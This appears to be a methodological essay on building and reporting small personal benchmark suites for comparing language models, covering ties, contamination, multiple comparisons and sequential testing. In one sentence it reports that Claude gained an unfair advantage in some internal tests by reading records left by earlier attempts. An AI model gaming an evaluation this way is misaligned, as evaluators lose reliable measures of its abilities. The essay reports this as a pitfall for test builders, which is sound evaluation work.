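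Counting how many kinds of task each model wins doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three models rank A, B, C on puzzles, B, C, A on arguments and C, A, B on planning. A then beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner. This is an old voting paradox. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a growing body of research that treats benchmarks as elections, with tasks as the voters. It cites Zhang and Hardt, who found a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking. Adding more kinds of task makes a suite a better sample of a broad capability, but can make its ranking easier to upset.

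### Carlini's suite

If an order depends on weights, users can choose weights that match their own work. Public benchmarks may match it badly even when their results are statistically strong. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, the programmer Luu looks at DeepSWE, a coding benchmark of 113 tasks on which GPT-5.5 scores 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better on 22, and they tied on 34. An exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so luck is a poor explanation. But Luu considers the result personally meaningless, because only four of the 79 tasks that separated the models were in a programming language for which Luu often uses AI, and only one of those vaguely resembled a job from the past year.

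Carlini built a personal suite from real conversations with models. These were mostly requests to start a new program from a description, change existing code, or find something that is hard to phrase as a search query. When a request depended too much on its context to grade automatically, Carlini wrote a new question that kept only the essential part.

Each test is a chain of steps ending in a check. In one test, a model must write a C program that draws an American flag. Software extracts the code from the reply, runs it in an isolated environment and shows the resulting image to a second model, which must name the flag. The test passes if that answer contains "United States" or "USA". In another test, the model gets up to four turns to create a code repository by issuing commands, and the software checks whether it succeeded. Running the code is a stricter test than reading it, but the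 flag check would also pass an answer like "this is not the flag of the United States".

The tests use plain prompts, with no tricks to get better answers, because that is how Carlini normally prompts models. The results page shows every model's output on every test, which made specific weaknesses visible in early 2024. GPT-4 could navigate a live database but most other models could not, and no model recognized uuencoding, an obsolete way of turning files into text.

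Carlini says the benchmark is not a good measure of general capability, calls it "a benchmark for me" and does not want it used in serious academic work. Carlini just wants the right answer and does not care whether a model reasoned its way to it or had memorized it, so most of the difficulties about defining reasoning do not arise.

The strongest case for a hand-written suite is that it can represent one person's requests, which are much easier to define and sample than "reasoning". Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-sampled set can have higher validity than a large one. Someone with a few hundred recorded requests could learn more about their own needs from 100 of them than from thousands of exam questions. If they keep the suite private, developers also can't train on its answers.

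The resulting claim applies only to that user's tasks. Carlini notes that other people's questions may be quite different and encourages them to write their own tests. The suite is an imperfect sample even of Carlini's own tasks. It includes some tests that Carlini calls completely useless, such as turning film titles into emoji, and in a plain pass rate these count as much as a daily task. It also reflects what seemed worth asking a model by February 2024, and people ask for more substantial work as models improve. Luu reports that even a benchmark that resembles a task can give the opposite result from the task itself.

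### Agreement with broad measures

Ranking models in the same order as a broad index is weak evidence that a small suite measures general capability, because high correlations are common. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with a median of 0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 across categories. Individual benchmarks correlate with the ECI at a median of 0.90, but each is also an input to the index. *Messier* (2026) estimated models' abilities from a large pool of existing results on agent tasks, and its estimates correlated with the ECI at 0.84 across 74 models.

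None of these figures comes from a hand-written suite of a few dozen cases, which would probably agree less well because its scores are noisier. The figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. *The Price of Intelligence* built a measure of capability that correlated with the ECI at 0.93 across 504 models, but says that almost any competent measure would pass this check. Its own measure also correlated with models' release dates at 0.88, so ranking models by age, without running any of them, could produce a very high correlation too.

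Such numbers come from comparing models that are far apart, as with the KR-20 figures for SWE-bench Verified. If scores on the suite and the index are jointly normal, the correlation determines how often the two order a pair of models the same way. The table gives this probability for different gaps on the index, in standard deviations across all the models.

| Gap on the index | Correlation 0.73 | Correlation 0.84 | Correlation 0.93 |
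|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 72% | 83% |
| 1 | 79% | 87% | 97% |
| 2 | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With a correlation of 0.84, the suite would almost always agree with the index on which of two models is better if they were two standard deviations apart, but would agree little more often than chance if they were a tenth of a standard deviation apart. When Ho and colleagues wrote their paper, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly half the standard deviation of the scores they list for 17 notable models. Even a comparison of the first model with the tenth would therefore fall near the 0.5 row.

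*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks using results up to January 2024. The benchmarks agreed less on how to order closely ranked models than on how to order randomly chosen ones, and they almost never agreed on the top three.

Testing only a few models also makes the correlation unreliable. Perlitz and colleagues found that the agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models they included. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between one safety score and MMLU fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty. A tester therefore learns very little from finding that a suite correlates with the ECI across nine models.

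Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. If a personal suite ranks models differently from the ECI, the suite may be noisy, or it may measure something about the user's work that the index averages away, which is the reason to have a personal suite.

### Once the cases are public

Publishing a suite lets other people check it, but it also lets developers train on it. B fails twelve cases in the invented suite, and its developer could put it ahead by teaching it to pass only four of them, such as the four puzzle variants.

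In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many parts of a public benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a part makes the model best at it. When models were ranked by average score, the median number needed was 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects and 13 of BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks. When they were ranked by how often each model beats each of the others, the medians rose to 44.5 subjects and 22 tasks. A close runner-up would usually need fewer.

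Bean and colleagues note that published cases can get into training data even when developers act in good faith, and that models scored significantly lower on new questions written to resemble GSM8K than on GSM8K itself. Carlini doesn't mind memorization, which is reasonable when a model memorized an answer from elsewhere on the internet, because it may have memorized the answer to Carlini's next question too. But if the model learned the answers from the published suite, its score rises without the model becoming more useful to Carlini.

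The most famous published case is probably Willison's request for SVG code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) argues that a developer who trained a model on this request would get caught, because the model would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested this with eight animals and six vehicles. Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, and another model rated the 1,008 images from 1 to 5.

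The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. After adjusting for how hard each combination is to draw, no model did significantly better on it than expected from its other drawings. The test could easily miss a small effect, though, since the margins of error averaged about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Willison (2026) called the method far more diligent than his own spot checks.

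It also could not detect a developer that trained its model on SVG drawings in general, which Castillo says Google does openly. Such a model really is better at drawing, so its score measures drawing accurately, but the score is a worse guide to whatever else people hoped to infer from it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, but the rankings became much more alike after every model had received the same kind of preparation for each set. Part of the original difference apparently came from how familiar each model was with the type of task.

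Keeping a suite private prevents developers from training on its exact cases, provided they don't train on the prompts that testers send them. A model can still have an advantage from training on similar cases. If A's developer trained it heavily on logic puzzles and B's did not, A will lead on private suites of new puzzles but may be no better than B at other kinds of reasoning.

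## How to build and report a small suite

The tester in the invented example wrote 30 cases, counted the passes and only then noticed that four were the same puzzle. By then, any decision about those four would help one of the models. Counting them as one case makes the result a tie, and dropping them puts B ahead. If the tester had decided before running the models, nobody could suspect the tester of favoring one. The same is true of the difficulty labels, the weights and the rules for passing, so it is best to settle them all before the first run.

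### Before running any model

The tester should start by writing down a claim that specifies which problems the cases are a sample of, such as "A solves more of the scheduling and logic problems that our office gets" rather than "A reasons better than B". They can then log every such problem for a month, including the ones that the current model handled well, and have a program pick 30 at random. Random selection keeps the tester's taste from influencing which cases are chosen, and the formulas for the margin of error assume a random sample.

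Anthropic's guide suggests similar sources, such as the checks a team already does by hand before a release, its bug tracker and its support queue. The last two contain mostly failures of the current model, so they would bias a comparison against it. The guide also recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. When engineers tested web search in Claude, they included questions that needed a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. A suite with only the first kind would reward a model that searches for everything.

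A case is clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. Writing out one answer that passes shows that the case is solvable and that the grader works. If a leading model fails a case on every one of many runs, Anthropic's engineers suspect the case before the model. (To keep the comparison fair, the tester should do this check with a model that is not in it.)

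Even professional test builders get graders wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to less restrictive agent software, the score rose to 95%. Agents also need a clean environment for every run. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier attempts.

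If a language model does the grading, the tester needs some human grades to correct the model's bias. Arawjo simulated a judge that rewards length and used it to compare two versions of a writing assistant on 60 transcripts. The judge scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, but after a correction based on 15 hand-graded answers per version, the plainer version was 1.43 points ahead. Arawjo recommends hand-grading at least 30 answers per version. A 30-case suite produces only 30 answers per model, so a tester comparing two models may as well grade all 60 by hand, without knowing which model wrote which.

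The tester should also write down, with a date:

- how much each case counts, which is one point unless the real work gives a reason for something else;
- the difficulty labels, if any, and where they come from;
- which cases are related, and whether a group counts as one case or several;
- how many times each model will run, and the smallest gap that would change a decision.

### Reporting the example

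The tester should repeat the runs on all 30 cases, not just the nine on which A and B differed, because the models can match by luck as well as differ by luck.

The most useful thing to publish is a table with a row for each case, giving its label, its group and how often each model passed. Readers can work out everything else from that, including results under weights the tester didn't choose. For the invented suite, with its single run per case, the checks give:

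| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Passes out of 30 | A 21, B 18 |
| Exact paired test | A wins 6 of the 9 discordant cases, p = 0.51 |
| 95% interval for the gap | From 11 points in B's favour to 29 in A's |
| Leave out any one case | A leads by 2 to 4 |
| Leave out the four puzzle variants | B leads by 18 to 17 |
| Change the share of hard cases | B leads on average below about 13%, A above |

Leaving out single cases makes A's lead look safe, because no one case can remove a lead of three. Only leaving out the whole group exposes the problem, which is why the tester has to mark related cases. An honest conclusion takes two sentences:

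> In one run of 30 cases, A passed 21 and B passed 18. This is effectively a tie, because two equally good models that differed on nine cases would be at least this far apart about half the time. A's lead comes from four versions of one puzzle. Without them, B leads 18 to 17, so the suite does not show which model reasons better.

### What a few dozen cases are enough for

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 cases, partly because early changes have large effects. It is also easier to turn requirements into cases while a team is still deciding what its product should do than to work out later, from a running system, what counts as success. Written cases can also settle disagreements between engineers who interpret the same specification differently in an unusual situation.

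These are good reasons to write a suite early, and they apply even if the suite cannot distinguish two models of similar ability. The guide warns that a mature product may need a larger and harder suite to detect smaller effects. Qodo, a startup that makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's single-attempt tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Arawjo's program sets a minimum of 15 cases, below which it prints no statistics. This cutoff is based loosely on simulations.

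Finding failures takes the fewest cases. If a model fails 10% of the tasks of some kind, a random sample of 30 will include at least one failure 96% of the time. If it fails 2%, the chance is 45%. A failure that someone has read and confirmed needs no significance test, because the claim is only that the model can fail in this way.

A small suite can also catch regressions, which are tasks that a product used to handle and no longer does. Anthropic keeps a separate suite for this, with a pass rate near 100%, and adds cases from its harder suite once the product has mastered them. Some false alarms are unavoidable, since a product that passes each of 30 cases 99% of the time will fail at least one in about a quarter of test rounds. Rerunning the failed case usually shows whether the failure was chance, because an unchanged product would fail it again only 1% of the time. It is easier to miss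 the opposite mistake of concluding too early that the product has mastered a case. A product that passes a case three times in four will still pass it three times in a row 42% of the time.

Thirty cases are also enough to reject a much weaker model. Suppose one model passes 80% of such tasks, another passes 40%, and their results differ on half of the tasks. With 30 independent cases per suite, the weaker model would tie or lead in fewer than one in a thousand suites, and the difference would be significant under the exact paired test in about nine in ten.

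### What to do about a tie

A tie on a small suite means that the suite didn't separate the models, not that they are equal. If A and B had the same overall score but differed on 30% of cases, it would take about 115 cases to narrow the 95% interval for the difference in their scores to 10 points either way. After a tie, it is often sensible to stop testing and choose the cheaper or faster model.

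If the choice matters more than that, the smallest gap worth acting on determines how many cases to add. By the earlier sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap requires about 230 cases, or 200 more than the suite has now. A 20-point gap requires only about 20 more. The true numbers are slightly higher because the four related puzzle variants provide less information than four independent cases.

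The new cases should come from the same written list, chosen by the same random method. If the list has run out, someone who hasn't seen the scores should write the new cases. A tester who knows that A won on puzzles and lost elsewhere can't easily write an even-handed set, because they can predict how each choice of topic will affect the lead.

Testing after each addition and stopping at the first significant result makes a false finding more likely, because each test is another chance for luck to produce one. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 series of fair coin tosses, which behave like the discordant cases of two equally good models. Testing each series after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, at the usual 5% threshold, gave a false finding in 16.5% of them. If two models are equally good, a tester who checks after every case and never stops adding cases is certain to get a significant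 result eventually.

Planning the looks in advance fixes this. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method from clinical trials in which each planned look uses the same stricter threshold, about 0.029 instead of 0.05 for two equally spaced looks and about 0.016 for five. The plan can include other reasons to stop, such as when the models are clearly within 2 points of each other or a useful difference has become unlikely.

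They tried this on 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50 on a leaderboard for systems that handle images and text. A fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55% of the pairs, and the sequential method separated 76%, partly because it could use more examples on close pairs. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed less than 40% of the benchmark, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it. However, the method added examples in batches of 100 and relies on the normal approximation, so it doesn't transfer directly to a suite that grows by five cases at a time.

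For a hand-written suite, the simplest plan is to run two exact tests, one on the first 30 cases and one on the full set, each at a significance threshold of 0.025. This raises the total number of cases needed to detect a 10-point gap from about 230 to about 275.

Some methods let researchers check the results at any time. The coin-toss simulation also included a test that keeps a running ratio of how well the assumption of a biased coin predicts the results to how well the assumption of a fair coin does. The test declares a difference only when the ratio reaches 20. It gave false findings in 3.1% of the series, even though it could stop after any toss.

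*Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) shows how a tester can continue after an inconclusive result. Instead of a yes or no, the first test has to return a number between 0 and 1 that averages at most 0.05 when the models are equal. The tester then uses this number as the threshold for a second test on new cases. Because the threshold averages at most 0.05, the overall chance of a false finding is also at most 0.05. An ordinary test returns 0 when it comes out negative, so the tester can't continue from it and has to choose a test that can return intermediate values at the start.

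### Comparing eight models

Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight are equally good and the significance test for each pair has an actual false-alarm rate of 5%, the top scorer will be significantly ahead of at least one other model about half the time. With only two models, this would happen 5% of the time. On 30 cases, the exact test gives fewer false alarms than these figures.

Raw scores are just as misleading. If eight models are equally good and every pair differs on 30% of cases, the best scorer will typically finish about three cases above the group's average and six above the worst, so A's three-case lead in the example could be due to chance.

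Arawjo shows how this works on real data, with eight prompts that told a small model how to sort customer-support tickets. Arawjo ran all eight on 120 tickets, treated those results as the right answer, and then drew samples of 20 tickets. In 43% of the samples, the prompt with the highest score wasn't the best one. With a proper correction, the analysis ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of samples, along with about two of the other seven. The results for 80 tickets may be too optimistic, since a sample that large can contain most of the 120 tickets that define the right answer.

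Holm's method, a standard correction, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 28, the next with 0.05 ÷ 27, and so on until one fails. On 30 cases, one model must lead the other by at least 11 for the first pair to pass, for example by winning all 11 discordant cases. Most pairs will therefore remain unresolved, the term *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses for any pair whose interval for the difference includes zero.

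A *rank band* turns these results into something a reader can use. It gives the best and worst places a model could hold, and *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) calculates them by counting:

best place = 1 + number of models significantly ahead of it

worst place = number of models − number of models significantly behind it

Suppose we run six more models on the invented suite. After the correction, G scores significantly lower than A and C, and H scores significantly lower than A, C, B and D. No other pair differs significantly.

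| Model | Passes out of 30 | Significantly ahead of it | Significantly behind it | Rank band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0 | 2 | 1–6 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 2 | 1–6 |
| B | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1–7 |
| D | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1–7 |
| E | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1–8 |
| F | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1–8 |
| G | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3–8 |
| H | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5–8 |

The bands show that any of six models could be the best, although the scores seem to give eight separate places. The bands still support some decisions, because they rule H out of the top four and both G and H out of the top two. They also avoid a problem with sorting models into tied groups. E is tied with both A and H, but A is significantly ahead of H, so no grouping can describe all three. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) extends rank bands to leaderboards that people check repeatedly as results come in.

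The winner's score also needs correcting, because the model that comes first has usually benefited from luck as well as ability. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in prompt tuning, where a program tries many prompts and reports the best score. In tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven open models, the winner's reported score could be inflated enough to change whether a tuned prompt seemed worth using. To correct for this, the researchers fix the shortlist and set aside new questions. They repeatedly split these questions into two parts, use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the results. Someone with 30 cases can apply the same principle more simply by using them to drop the clear losers, then comparing the remaining models only on new cases.

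This also saves money, since you never run the weak models on the larger test. Perlitz and colleagues designed such a procedure for HELM, where testing one model can cost over $10,000. A new model starts with 20 examples from each group of tasks. If even an optimistic estimate of its rank is 20th or lower, testing stops. Otherwise testing continues with 50, then 200, then 1,000 and finally all the examples, with a stricter cutoff each time. For seven models not used to design it, the procedure gave nearly the same ranks as the full benchmark with as little as 1/200 of the computation.

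### Reusing results from earlier systems

When agents are costly to test, even a few dozen runs can be expensive, and a full benchmark can cost over $2,000 per system. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, reduce the cost by using traces from earlier systems. A trace records what an agent did on a task, including its plans, commands and error messages, so it gives more information than a pass or fail result.

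The method has a language model summarize each trace under headings specific to the task, such as how the agent found the faulty code and whether it tested its repair. A second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gives similar numbers. The method then predicts a new system's score from its position among the earlier systems. It combines this prediction with one from item response theory, which uses only passes and fails.

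They tested it on 107 systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. When predicting a system's score, they left out all other systems built on the same family of models. With one randomly chosen task, the average error was 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for item response theory alone and 14 for guessing the average score for every system. At an assumed $2 per run, getting the error below 10 points cost $2 per system with traces, $10 with item response theory alone and $40 with the plain pass rate. Traces helped less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where they reduced the one-task error from 14 points to 12.

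The reduction in tasks is smaller than it looks when the goal is to choose between two systems. Among SWE-bench pairs at least five points apart, one task per system identified the better system 88% of the time with traces, 79% with item response theory alone and 69% with the pass rate. With five tasks per system, all three methods were right more than 90% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, item response theory alone was best at every number of tasks tested. The test excluded pairs less than five points apart, which include most close rivals at the top of a leaderboard.

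The method also needs many earlier systems that attempted the same tasks. With five tasks and only 20 earlier systems, the average error was 8.1 points, compared with 6.3 for the full set. A new hand-written suite has no earlier systems, though saving every trace would slowly build a collection. Anyone who plans to summarize traces in bulk should check their provider's rules first, because one provider banned Johnson and Helm's account when it suspected them of copying its model's reasoning.
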